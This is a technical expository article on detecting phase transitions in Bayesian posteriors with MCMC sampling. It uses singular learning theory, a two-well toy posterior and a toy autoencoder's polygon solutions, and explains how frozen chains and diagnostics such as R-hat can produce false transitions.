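# Detecting which phase a Bayesian posterior occupies, and when it changes, by sampling

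## Phases of a posterior and what it means to occupy one

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is a probability distribution over a model's parameters, given the data. In the simplest models, it tightens around a single best value as data accumulate. In neural networks, mixture models and other models with hidden structure, most of the posterior probability may lie in one region of parameter space when the dataset is small and in a quite different region when it is large. The terms for this come from physics. A phase is a region of parameter space that one treats as a unit, usually the neighborhood of a critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero) or of a connected family of such points. A phase transition is the movement of posterior probability from one phase to another.

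The posterior of a neural network has no usable closed formula, so researchers explore it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that draw parameter values at random in proportion to their posterior probability. In principle, the share of draws that fall in a phase estimates its probability, but an algorithm can stay in one phase for its entire run, and its output then depends on where it started. Distinguishing a real transition from this failure requires a definition of occupancy that does not refer to any algorithm.

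### The posterior and its free energy

Take $n$ independent observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a model that assigns probability $p(x|w)$ to an observation $x$ when its parameters are $w$. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood,

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i|w),$$

and $L(w)$, without the subscript, is its expected value over fresh data. Given a prior distribution $\varphi(w)$, Bayes' rule yields the posterior

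$$p(w|D_n) = \frac{e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Because the exponent contains the factor $n$, a small difference in loss has a large effect on the posterior when $n$ is large. If two parameters have the same prior density and their losses differ by 0.01, the one with lower loss is about 1.1 times as probable after 10 observations and about 22,000 times as probable after 1,000.

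The free energy is $F_n = -\log Z_n$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that $F_n$ equals the posterior average of $nL_n(w)$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. The first term measures fit, and the second measures how far the data had to move the posterior from the prior to achieve that fit.

### Singular models and the learning coefficient

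How fast the free energy grows with $n$ depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, in calling a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which records how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters move, is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. A network with a single hidden unit, $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$, is singular because at $a = 0$ every value of $b$ gives the same function. Larger networks have many more directions in which the parameters can move without changing the function.

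The volume of near-optimal parameters measures this degeneracy. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its value at the minimum. For the one-parameter loss $w^2$, this region is the interval where $w^2 < \epsilon$, which has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. For $w^4$ the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$ the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the quartic interval is ten times as long, and this ratio grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the exponent of $\epsilon$, which is 1/2 for the quadratic minimum and 1/4 for the quartic.

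In general the volume behaves like $c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}$, where the multiplicity $m$ is a positive integer and equals 1 in both examples. Lau and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as a measure of complexity, since halving an already small tolerance requires about $\lambda$ more bits to specify the parameters. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that $\lambda$ falls below $d/2$ whenever the optimal parameters form a curve or a larger set. It is also below $d/2$ in the quartic example, where the optimum is a single point.

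The exponent enters the free energy through the integral $Z_n$. If the prior is flat near the minimum, the relevant integrals are

$$\int e^{-nw^2}dw = \sqrt{\pi}\,n^{-1/2}, \qquad \int e^{-nw^4}dw \approx 1.81\,n^{-1/4}.$$

Their negative logarithms are $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ and $\frac{1}{4}\log n$, each plus a constant. Roughly speaking, the posterior retains the parameters whose loss is within $1/n$ of the minimum, and the volume of that set shrinks as $n^{-\lambda}$. Watanabe proved that, under technical conditions on the model, the prior and the source of the data, the same holds for singular models in general:

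$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n + r_n,$$

where $w_0$ is an optimal parameter. The remainder $r_n$ has two parts: $-(m-1)\log\log n$, which vanishes when $m = 1$, and a term that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. The bounded term is not a fixed number. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) writes its leading part as a random variable that depends on the sample.

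### Occupancy and the critical sample size

Divide parameter space into regions $W_\alpha$ that cover it without overlapping. The integral $Z_n$ is then a sum of one integral per region, and each region has a local free energy

$$F_\alpha = -\log\int_{W_\alpha} e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The posterior probability of region $\alpha$, its occupancy, is its share of the sum:

$$P_\alpha = \frac{e^{-F_\alpha}}{\sum_\gamma e^{-F_\gamma}}.$$

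This formula is exact. The region with the lowest local free energy has the highest occupancy, and a gap of only 3 between two local free energies gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower one.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, apply Watanabe's expansion to each region separately and obtain

$$F_\alpha \approx nL_\alpha + \lambda_\alpha\log n + c_\alpha.$$

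Here $L_\alpha$ is the loss at the best parameter in the region and $\lambda_\alpha$ is the learning coefficient there. The term $c_\alpha$ includes the effect of the prior and all terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$, and Chen and colleagues treat it as a constant. The expansion is for large $n$, but a transition happens at a particular $n$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theory alone may not be enough to determine whether the approximation holds there, which is one reason to sample.

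Consider two phases, A and B, and write $\Delta L = L_B - L_A$, with $\Delta\lambda$ and $\Delta c$ for the corresponding differences. The critical sample size is the $n$ at which the two local free energies are equal, which makes it the root of

$$n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\log n + \Delta c = 0.$$

Typically, B has the lower loss and the higher learning coefficient. The logarithmic term then favours A at small $n$, and the linear term favours B once $n$ is large. If B has the lower loss, learning coefficient and constant term, it has more posterior mass at every sample size and there is no transition.

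If $\Delta L = -0.01$, $\Delta\lambda = 1$ and $\Delta c = 0$, the equation becomes $n/\log n = 100$, so $n \approx 647$. (There is a second root near $n = 1$, where the large-$n$ formula doesn't apply.) Setting $\Delta c$ to 1 raises the critical sample size to about 764, and setting it to $-1$ lowers it to about 527. The ratio of $\Delta\lambda$ to $\Delta L$ largely determines the critical sample size, but these changes in $\Delta c$, which nobody can calculate accurately, still shift it by nearly a fifth.

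*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes the posterior as jumping from one region to another at a critical sample size. At finite $n$ the jump can be gradual. With the numbers above and $\Delta c = 0$, the occupancy of B rises from 10% at $n = 372$ to 90% at $n = 900$. Sample size is also not the same as training time. Elliott and colleagues regard the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, and its connection to the stages of ordinary gradient training as a conjecture.

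### The choice of regions

The analyst has to choose the regions, because the occupancy formula does not determine their boundaries. Elliott and colleagues, for example, use an agent's regret in place of the loss and define a free energy for any open subset of parameter space. Every occupancy figure therefore depends on the rule used to assign sampled parameters to regions.

One natural rule uses basins of attraction. Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon (2025), in *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions*, assign each point to the peak reached by following the gradient of the density uphill. They warn that the basins become complicated in high dimensions and that a numerical optimiser may misplace their boundaries. Another option is to classify samples by a visible feature of the parameters, as Chen and colleagues do for their toy autoencoder, though they admit that their procedure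 is not error-free. The analyst must also decide whether to pool copies of a solution that differ only by a symmetry, such as a reordering of hidden units. Pooling $k$ equivalent copies lowers the local free energy by $\log k$.

The choice of rule matters more when $n$ is small. When $n$ is large and each minimum sits well inside its region, the probability near the boundaries is exponentially small, so any two sensible rules will agree. At small $n$, a good part of the posterior lies far from every critical point, so occupancy depends as much on the rule as on the posterior.

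### Variation between datasets

The critical sample size equation uses the expected loss $L$, but the posterior depends on $L_n$, the loss on the observed data. Across datasets, the quantity $n[L_n(w_B) - L_n(w_A)]$ is a sum of $n$ independent terms, one for each observation. If a single term has mean $\Delta L$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum has mean $n\Delta L$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. In the example above, if $\sigma = 0.1$, the standard deviation of the sum at the critical sample size of 647 is 2.5. Even with no sampling error, phase B then has a posterior probability of 7% for a dataset one standard deviation to one side of the mean and 93% for a dataset equally far to the other side.

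A two-point model shows how large the effect can be. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a model of coin tosses that allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. If the coin is fair, the two values are equally bad, yet the posterior odds of 0.8 against 0.2 are 4 raised to the power of heads minus tails. In 100 tosses, 55 heads and 45 tails is an ordinary result, and it produces odds of about a million to one in favor of 0.8.

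Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, study two competing models whose expected difference in log-likelihood is no larger than order $\sqrt{n}$. They prove that as $n$ grows, the posterior probability of the first model comes close to 1 in some datasets and close to 0 in the others. The proportion of datasets in each group depends on the ratio of the mean difference to its standard deviation. Even a clearly worse model can receive nearly all of the posterior by chance. In one comparison of two incorrect normal models, *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) finds that the worse model receives more than 99% of the posterior in 5.04% of datasets of size 100.

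These results concern separate models. Applying them to phases is a fairly safe inference, because a phase amounts to a model whose parameters must stay within a region. An average occupancy of 50% over ten datasets may therefore mean an even split in every dataset, or complete dominance by A in five and by B in the other five. If the experimenter adds observations to one growing dataset, the more probable phase may switch between A and B several times before it stays B. A working sampler can therefore give different results on different datasets, but runs on the same dataset should agree.

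### How the samplers work

A Markov chain sampler generates a sequence of parameter values, drawing each at random based on the one before. The rule for drawing the next value ensures that, in a long enough run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

The Metropolis algorithm proposes a small random move from $w$ to $w'$ and accepts it with probability $\min\{1, p(w'|D_n)/p(w|D_n)\}$. If it rejects the move, the chain stays at $w$. It always accepts moves to more probable parameters. With a flat prior, a move that raises the loss by 0.01 is accepted 37% of the time at $n = 100$ and about once in 22,000 attempts at $n = 1{,}000$.

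Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the parameters a fictitious momentum and uses the gradient to simulate their motion, which lets a single step cover a long distance. It then accepts or rejects the end point. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) is a variant that automatically stops each simulated path when it begins to double back.

Langevin sampling takes a small gradient step towards higher posterior probability and adds Gaussian noise. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) computes the gradient on a small batch of the data, so each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, as Lau and colleagues point out. The usual version has no acceptance test, so its samples follow the posterior only approximately.

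A chain mixes if it moves among all the regions of high probability, in the right proportions, within the length of the run. Separate phases make mixing difficult. To cross the valley of low probability between them by small moves, a chain needs many unfavourable steps in a row, while every step back towards the phase it is leaving is accepted at once. Łatuszyński and colleagues show that for such samplers the crossing time typically grows exponentially with the dimension or with the distance between the peaks, and that a similar bound is available for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. More data make crossing harder, because the valley's depth in log-probability is roughly $n$ times the height of the barrier in the loss.

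One remedy is to flatten the distribution. The tempered posterior at inverse temperature $\beta$ is

$$p_\beta(w|D_n) \propto e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w),$$

which is the ordinary posterior at $\beta = 1$ and the prior at $\beta = 0$. Lowering $\beta$ lowers the barriers, but it changes the occupancies as well. To a first approximation $n\beta$ takes the place of $n$ in the local free energy, so tempering resembles throwing data away, and it shifts probability towards phases with high loss and a low learning coefficient. Łatuszyński and colleagues describe a related effect when they temper the whole density, prior included: a narrow peak loses probability to a broad one. A sampler that crosses freely at $\beta = 0.1$ has therefore not yet measured occupancy at $\beta = 1$.

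### The measurement problem

Samples from a chain that never leaves a phase can be used to estimate a good deal about it, including its average loss and its shape, but not how much of the posterior it holds, because every sample comes from inside the phase. The identity for the free energy, which also applies to a single region, shows what is missing. An average over the samples estimates the first term, the expected value of $nL_n$. The second term, the divergence from the prior, requires the normalised density, which the sampler never computes.

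Running more chains does not help if all of them are frozen, because the fraction that ends up in each phase then depends on where the chains started. *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) observes that chains may each look well mixed while together they miss some modes (peaks of the posterior) or give them the wrong weights. The standard diagnostic, $\hat{R}$, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A large value shows that the chains disagree, but it does not distinguish chains that have settled in different phases from chains that mix badly in a single one. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) suggests discarding modes with almost no probability after roughly estimating the mass in each, but a frozen chain cannot provide that estimate.

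Two ways of measuring relative occupancy remain. The first is to build a sampler whose chains cross between the phases in both directions, often enough that the time spent in each gives a reliable estimate. The second is to estimate the local free energy of each phase separately, for instance by thermodynamic integration over a series of tempered posteriors, and then take the difference.

Separate estimates of the local free energies have to be very accurate, because the free energies may run to hundreds or thousands, yet an error of 1 in their difference changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. An error of 0.5 in $\Delta\lambda$ at $n = 1{,}000$ changes them by a factor of 32. This method also requires a list of the phases in advance, and if a phase with appreciable probability is missing from the sum in the denominator, every other occupancy is overestimated.

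## A one-parameter posterior with two wells and an exact answer

When a model has only one parameter, its posterior is a curve that anyone can integrate, so there is a correct value to set beside every occupancy estimated from samples. Take the loss

$$K(w) = \min\{\,0.01 + (w+1)^4,\ (w-1)^2\,\}$$

with a flat prior on $[-3, 3]$. Its graph has two wells. Well A has its bottom at $w = -1$, where the loss is 0.01 and the curve is quartic, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Well B has its bottom at $w = 1$, where the loss is zero and the curve is quadratic, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The two curves meet in a sharp ridge near $w = 0$, about 1 higher than either bottom, and this ridge is the boundary between the two phases.

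$K(w)$ takes the place of $L_n(w)$ and does not depend on any data, so there is no variation between datasets to allow for.

### The exact occupancies

The integrals for quadratic and quartic minima give the posterior mass of each well before normalisation:

$$Z_A = 1.813\,n^{-1/4}e^{-0.01n}, \qquad Z_B = 1.772\,n^{-1/2}.$$

Their ratio is the odds of A to B,

$$\frac{P_A}{P_B} = 1.023\,n^{1/4}e^{-0.01n}.$$

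The integrals run over the whole line, although each well stops at the ridge and at the edge of the prior. At $n = 10$ this approximation changes the odds by less than one part in 100,000, and the error shrinks as $n$ grows.

| $n$ | Odds of A to B | Occupancy of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 25 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 122 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.52 | 34% |
| 300 | 0.21 | 17% |
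| 500 | 0.03 | 3% |

The critical sample size is 122. A's share peaks at $n = 25$, where an additional observation helps A through its lower learning coefficient as much as it hurts A through its higher loss. The share doesn't fall to 10% until about $n = 370$, so the transition is slow. A never dominates, and even at the peak a working sampler should spend more than a third of its time in B.

### How long a crossing takes

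A sampler is local if its steps are much shorter than the distance of 2 between the wells. To get from B to A, a local sampler must cross the ridge, where the posterior density is about $e^{-n}$ times the density at the bottom of B. Each unit increase in $n$ therefore makes visits to the ridge, and so crossings, about 2.7 times rarer.

Physicists studied this waiting time long before statisticians needed it. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the theory for a particle that slides downhill under random noise of strength $\varepsilon$. The mean time to pass from one minimum to another grows as the exponential of the barrier height divided by $\varepsilon$. For continuous Langevin sampling of this posterior, $\varepsilon$ is $1/n$. The best-known version of the law also divides by the curvature at the starting minimum, which is zero in well A, but in one dimension Berglund gives an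 exact integral that avoids this difficulty. For large $n$ it yields

$$T_{B\to A} \approx 1.33\,n^{-1/2}e^{1.003n}, \qquad T_{A\to B} \approx 1.36\,n^{-1/4}e^{0.993n}.$$

Each waiting time is proportional to the posterior mass of the well the particle is leaving, and the ratio $T_{A\to B}/T_{B\to A}$ is exactly the odds of A to B. A chain that crosses often therefore spends the right proportion of its time in each well.

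Using gradients and momentum does not remove the exponential wait to cross between wells. In Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulated path can clear the ridge only if its total energy, potential plus kinetic, exceeds the ridge's height. In well B the total energy follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so a fraction of about $e^{-n}$ of the paths have enough. More generally, *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk* (Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith, 2018) shows that, for a specific class of densities with several peaks, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the random-walk Metropolis algorithm have the same spectral gap, which measures how fast a chain forgets its start.

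If a crossing takes about $e^n$ steps, a run freezes when $e^n$ reaches the length of the run. A run of 100,000 steps freezes near $n = 12$ and one of ten million near $n = 16$. These figures ignore the factor in front of the exponential, which depends on the sampler. For a Metropolis walk on the multiples of 0.1 that proposes a move of 0.1 left or right at each step, the exact mean time from B to A at $n = 12$ is 3.6 million steps. With this sampler, the two runs freeze near $n = 8$ and $n = 13$ instead.

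Such corrections shift the freezing point by a few units, but the true transition is more than a hundred units away. At $n = 122$ a crossing takes about $10^{53}$ steps, so no local sampler will observe one without help such as tempering.

### The false transition

What would a researcher see who ran a local sampler at each $n$ and plotted the share of time in A? Berglund describes escape from a well as a series of repeated attempts, each with the same small chance of success, so the time to escape follows a roughly exponential distribution. The chain then behaves like a switch that flips at a constant rate in each direction. If $p$ is the true occupancy of A and $x$ is the run length multiplied by the sum of the two flipping rates, a chain started in A spends on average a share

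$$p + (1-p)\,\frac{1-e^{-x}}{x}$$

of its run there. When $x$ is large this is $p$, and when $x$ is small it is 1. The table below assumes that a chain leaves B once in $e^n$ steps on average, and leaves A less often by the factor that the odds require.

| $n$ | Exact occupancy of A | 100,000 steps, start in A | 100,000 steps, start in B | Ten million steps, start in A | Ten million steps, start in B |
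|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61% | 62% | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| 10 | 62% | 67% | 54% | 62% | 62% |
| 12 | 63% | 87% | 23% | 63% | 62% |
| 14 | 63% | 98% | 4% | 66% | 58% |
| 16 | 64% | 100% | 1% | 81% | 34% |
| 18 | 64% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 7% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |

Over this range, the exact occupancy of A changes by three percentage points, but the estimate from chains started in A rises to 100% and the estimate from chains started in B falls to zero.

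The second error is more dangerous because it looks like what the theory predicts. A researcher who started every short chain at the parameter with the lowest loss would see the samples move from the simpler phase to the more accurate one between $n = 8$ and $n = 14$. The change is in the right direction and the curve is smooth, but the critical sample size is wrong by a factor of ten.

Above the freezing point, an average over chains started in both wells equals the proportion that started in A. If the starts come from the flat prior, about half fall on each side of the ridge, and the estimate stays at 50% for every larger $n$. This happens to be correct at $n = 122$, but it is off by 47 percentage points at $n = 500$.

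Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, give an example of the same failure with data. They draw 30 points from a mixture of two normal clusters, centred at 5 and $-5$ with weights 2/3 and 1/3, and fit a model with known weights and unknown centres. The posterior has a second, incorrect mode with the two centres swapped. Four of eight chains get trapped there. If 20 of the 30 points fall in the larger cluster, the odds against the incorrect mode are $2^{10}$, or about a thousand to one, yet half of the samples come from it.

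To remedy this, Yao and colleagues weight the chains by how well the weighted combination predicts held-out data, a method called stacking. Stacking is useful for prediction, but it does not measure occupancy because, as they note, the weights are not the posterior masses of the modes. In another of their examples, one mode holds all but about one part in a million of the posterior, yet stacking gives it a weight of 0.52.

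### R-hat and effective sample size

Researchers usually check for such failures with two numbers. The first is $\hat{R}$. For $M$ chains of $N$ draws each, let $V_w$ be the average variance within a chain and $V_b$ the variance of the $M$ chain means. Then

$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}V_w + V_b}{V_w}}.$$

If all the chains sample the same distribution, $V_b$ is small and $\hat{R}$ is close to 1.

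The version now in common use comes from *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019). It splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so that drift within a chain shows up as a difference between its halves. It then replaces each draw by its rank among all the draws and converts the ranks to normal scores, which keeps the statistic meaningful when the variance is infinite. Finally, it repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median and reports the larger of the two results. The second calculation detects chains with the same centre but different spreads. On its own it would miss chains frozen at $-1$ and $1$, since both lie about the same distance from a median near zero.

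The second number is the effective sample size (ESS), the number of independent draws that would estimate an average as precisely as the correlated draws of the chain do. For a single chain it is

$$\frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{t\ge1}\rho_t},$$

where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart. Vehtari and colleagues combine this with the disagreement between chains. They recommend at least four chains, an $\hat{R}$ below 1.01 and an ESS above 400. The older limit for $\hat{R}$ was 1.1.

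Both numbers describe one quantity at a time. For occupancy, that quantity is the phase indicator, which equals 1 when the chain is in A and 0 when it is in B, so its average is the estimated occupancy. Vehtari and colleagues apply ESS to similar indicators, which record whether a parameter lies below some value. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, develop a version of $\hat{R}$ that focuses on quantiles and detects some failures that other versions miss. They still call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

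The indicator gives early warning while the chains still cross. Under the assumptions of the last table, the combined ESS of four chains of 100,000 steps falls below 400 just before $n = 7$, well before the chains freeze. It is about 109 at $n = 8$ and 15 at $n = 10$. At $n = 8$, $\hat{R}$ is typically about 1.04, which is above the new limit but below the old one.

The two recommended limits require nearly the same number of independent draws. If half a chain is equivalent to $m$ independent draws, $\hat{R}$ is about $\sqrt{1 + 1/m}$. A value of 1.01 therefore corresponds to $m = 50$, or 400 independent draws across the eight halves of four chains.

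Once the chains freeze, the result depends on which wells they are in. With two chains in each well at $n = 16$, the diagnostics make the failure obvious. For $w$, the formula applied to the half-chains (without ranks) gives an $\hat{R}$ of about 4.6. For the phase indicator, $\hat{R}$ is infinite because the indicator is constant within each chain but differs between chains. The combined ESS for $w$ is about 2. Vehtari and colleagues explain that it drops to roughly the number of separate modes the chains have found.

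If all four chains are in A, they agree on the mean and spread of $w$, so $\hat{R}$ is close to 1, and they move freely inside the well, so ESS is large. Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, tested this case with two equal Gaussian peaks and four gradient-based chains of 20,000 steps, all started in the same peak. In 30 repetitions, the largest $\hat{R}$ was 1.0023 and the smallest ESS was 4,858, although every chain missed half of the distribution. For the phase indicator, $\hat{R}$ is zero divided by zero, and a script that checks only for values above 1.01 will not flag it.

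This is because $\hat{R}$ measures only disagreement among the chains. Matsui Smola splits the average squared error of a set of chains into the variation among them and the squared error they share. When all four chains are in A at $n = 16$, the variation is zero and the shared error in the occupancy is 36 percentage points.

Chains can share an error even without separate wells. Vehtari and colleagues ran four chains of 400,000 iterations on a hierarchical model whose posterior narrows to a funnel, and kept every 200th draw from the second half. All four explored the narrow end equally badly, and the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from the value obtained with a better parameterisation. Plots of the ranks in each chain revealed the problem, but $\hat{R}$ and ESS did not.

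A large $\hat{R}$ does not indicate the sizes of the phases. *The MCMC convergence graph* computes $\hat{R}$ for every pair of chains and links the pairs that agree, so that each linked group corresponds to one explored mode. In a test on two equal Gaussian peaks, eight chains split into groups of five and three, with an overall $\hat{R}$ of 5.69. The formula above gives 5.68 using only the five-to-three split and the width of the peaks. It does not use the peaks' true weights, so $\hat{R}$ would be the same for quite different weights if the same chains froze in the same places.

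### Tests based on starting points and run length

The most informative test is to start at least one chain in every known phase. If the runs from A and from B give the same occupancy within their errors, the result no longer depends on where the chains started. In the example, the short runs fail this test clearly at $n = 12$, where the occupancies are 87% and 23%, and completely at $n = 16$. Raising $n$ in stages and then lowering it again also approaches the same posterior from different phases.

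Random starts are a weaker substitute. Four starts from the flat prior all land in the same well one time in eight, and eight starts do so one time in 128. If 5% of starts lead to a phase, four chains will all miss it 81% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 59 starts. Yao and colleagues recommend starting points more widely spread than the posterior, but note that the chains may still miss some region. *The MCMC convergence graph* requires at least two chains in each mode, because a chain that agrees with no other may have found a new mode or may have failed to mix.

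Changing the run length tests whether an apparent transition is a property of the posterior. The freezing point rises with the logarithm of the run length, by 0.7 when the run doubles and by 2.3 when it becomes ten times as long, while the true critical sample size stays the same. Recomputing the occupancies from the first tenth of each recorded chain provides part of this comparison without further sampling. Vehtari and colleagues suggest a related check, a plot of ESS against the number of draws, which should be close to a straight line through the origin.

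Doubling the run length at a single value of $n$ exposes poor sampling only near the freezing point. At $n = 12$, going from 100,000 to 200,000 steps changes the estimate from 87% to 79% for chains started in A and from 23% to 35% for chains started in B, so the two visibly converge. At $n = 16$, the estimate for chains started in A moves from 99.7% to 99.4%, a change too small to notice. A completely frozen chain gives a very stable estimate, so a researcher who takes stability as a sign of success will accept it.

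Counting round trips, in which a chain leaves a phase for the other and returns, measures the sampler's progress more directly. For two phases with exponential waiting times, the standard error of the estimated occupancy after $R$ round trips is about

$$p(1-p)\sqrt{2/R}.$$

When the phases are equally probable, ten round trips leave a standard error of 11 percentage points, and 200 reduce it to 2.5. The formula doesn't include the number of draws, so a million draws with ten round trips give the same standard error as a thousand draws with ten.

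Crossings in only one direction are much harder to interpret. If every chain leaves A for B and none returns, B may hold nearly all of the posterior, or the runs may have ended before a typical return. Runs with no crossings are even less informative. When the mean stay in a phase is a third of the run, a chain has only a 5% chance of never leaving, so a run without an exit suggests that the mean stay is longer than about a third of the run but doesn't set an upper limit on it.

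These tests can prove that a sampler has failed, but not that it has succeeded. Matsui Smola shows that no finite set of checks can prove success. If the checks compare $m$ averages with their correct values, we can shift probability among $m + 2$ separate regions of parameter space without changing any of those averages, because keeping them and the total probability fixed imposes only $m + 1$ linear conditions on $m + 2$ adjustable amounts. Matsui Smola then constructs a chain that starts from this wrong distribution, gradually approaches the right one, and passes every check at every finite time.

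This is a worst-case result, and typical samplers are not built to defeat a particular checklist. However, the theorem assumes that the correct averages are available for comparison, which makes the checks stronger than they are in practice. In a study of phases, the correct average of the indicator is the unknown occupancy, so researchers can only compare chains with one another.

The same failure occurs without any special construction if the example has a third well, C, with the same shape as B but a loss lower by 1, behind a ridge that stands 3 above the bottom of B. At $n = 8$, C holds 99.9% of the posterior. Long chains started in A and B cross between those two wells hundreds of times, all give an occupancy of 61% for A, and pass every test above. A local sampler would need about $e^{24}$ steps, or 26 billion, to reach C from B.

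## Polygons in a toy autoencoder: the transition from five corners to six

Chen and colleagues' toy autoencoder has 18 parameters, too many to integrate its posterior exactly. It is still unusually easy to study, because its expected loss has a closed formula and its low-loss critical points are regular polygons, recognisable in a plot. Chen and colleagues used the formula to predict the sample size at which the posterior moves from a polygon with five corners to one with six, then sampled the posterior to test the prediction.

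### Why the solutions are polygons

The network compresses six numbers into two and then tries to recover all six. Given an input $x$, it computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where $W$ is a matrix with two rows and six columns, $b$ is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column $W_i$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one of the six inputs.

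To generate an observation, Chen and colleagues pick one of the six inputs at random, draw its value $\mu$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and set the other five to zero. If they pick input $i$, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\,W_i\cdot W_j + b_j)$. Ideally, output $i$ equals $\mu$ and the other five outputs are zero.

Two arrows less than 90 degrees apart have a positive dot product, so each input leaks into the other's output. At most four arrows in a plane can avoid this. A negative bias blocks small leaks, but it also suppresses small values of the correct output. Longer arrows only partly make up for that. The best compromises spread the arrows evenly, which puts their tips at the corners of a regular polygon.

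Chen and colleagues prove that several such polygons are critical points of the loss. For six inputs they catalogue 18 families of critical points, and they do not claim that the list is complete. The transition involves three of them:

- The 5-gon has five arrows of length 1.17 with biases of −0.28. It ignores the sixth input, whose arrow is too short to matter and whose output is always zero.
- The 5+-gon has the same five arrows, but its sixth bias is 1/12. The sixth output is therefore a constant guess of 1/12, which is the average value of that input.
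- The 6-gon has six arrows of length 1.32 with biases of −0.62. It represents every input, but it returns zero for any value below about 0.35.

| Phase | Learning coefficient $\lambda$ | Loss $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5+-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Most of the 5-gon's loss comes from the input it does not represent. That input appears in one observation out of six, and its expected squared error when it appears is 1/3, so it contributes 0.056 of the total loss of 0.069.

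For these three phases, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the loss rises in 17 of the 6-gon's 18 directions and $\lambda$ is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth bias can take any negative value and the sixth arrow can move slightly in both dimensions without changing the loss. These three additional directions reduce $\lambda$ to 7. The 5+-gon lacks them because its sixth bias must equal 1/12 and its sixth arrow must have length zero.

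### The predicted critical sample size

From the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the loss changes by $\Delta L = -0.02055$ and the learning coefficient by $\Delta\lambda = 1.5$. For the constant term, Chen and colleagues use the prior. Under a standard normal prior, the negative log density at a parameter $w$ is $\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ plus a number that is the same everywhere. It comes to 6.378 for the 6-gon and 3.624 for the 5-gon, so the longer arrows and larger biases of the 6-gon give $\Delta c = 2.7535$. The log-odds of the 6-gon against the 5-gon are then

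$$0.02055\,n - 1.5\log n - 2.7535,$$

which is zero at $n = 601$. If $\Delta c$ were zero, the crossing would come at 445.

The same expression gives the width of the transition. Its slope is $0.02055 - 1.5/n$, or about 0.018 per observation at $n = 601$. As the 6-gon's occupancy rises from 10% to 90%, its log-odds rise from −2.2 to +2.2, which takes about 240 observations at that slope. Solving exactly puts 10% occupancy at $n = 477$ and 90% at $n = 721$.

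In this calculation, the 5+-gon never has the largest share of the posterior. Its share exceeds the 5-gon's only above about $n = 1{,}590$, and by then the 6-gon's share is far larger than either. At $n = 601$, the 5+-gon should hold about 0.2% of the posterior.

### What the constant leaves out

The prior density is one of several constant terms. Chen and colleagues note that the others are poorly understood in general and assume that the prior makes the leading contribution. For these two polygons, the closed-form loss is enough to estimate the other terms.

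In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the posterior is roughly Gaussian and its integral is $\sqrt{2\pi/(nh)}$. The factor of $n$ produces the $\lambda\log n$ term, and the factors of $2\pi$ and $h$ go into the constant. The 6-gon has three more such directions than the 5-gon. The 5-gon instead has a small range over which its idle arrow and bias can vary freely, and the prior mass of that range also goes into the constant. Both polygons also come in many copies, because the inputs can go around the polygon in any order and the 5-gon can drop any one of them.

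| Contribution | Effect on $\Delta c$ |
|---|---|
| Prior density at the polygon | +2.75 |
| Factors of $2\pi$ | −2.76 |
| Curvature of the loss | −3.23 |
| Free range of the idle arrow and bias | −1.51 |
| Copies and rotation | −0.03 |
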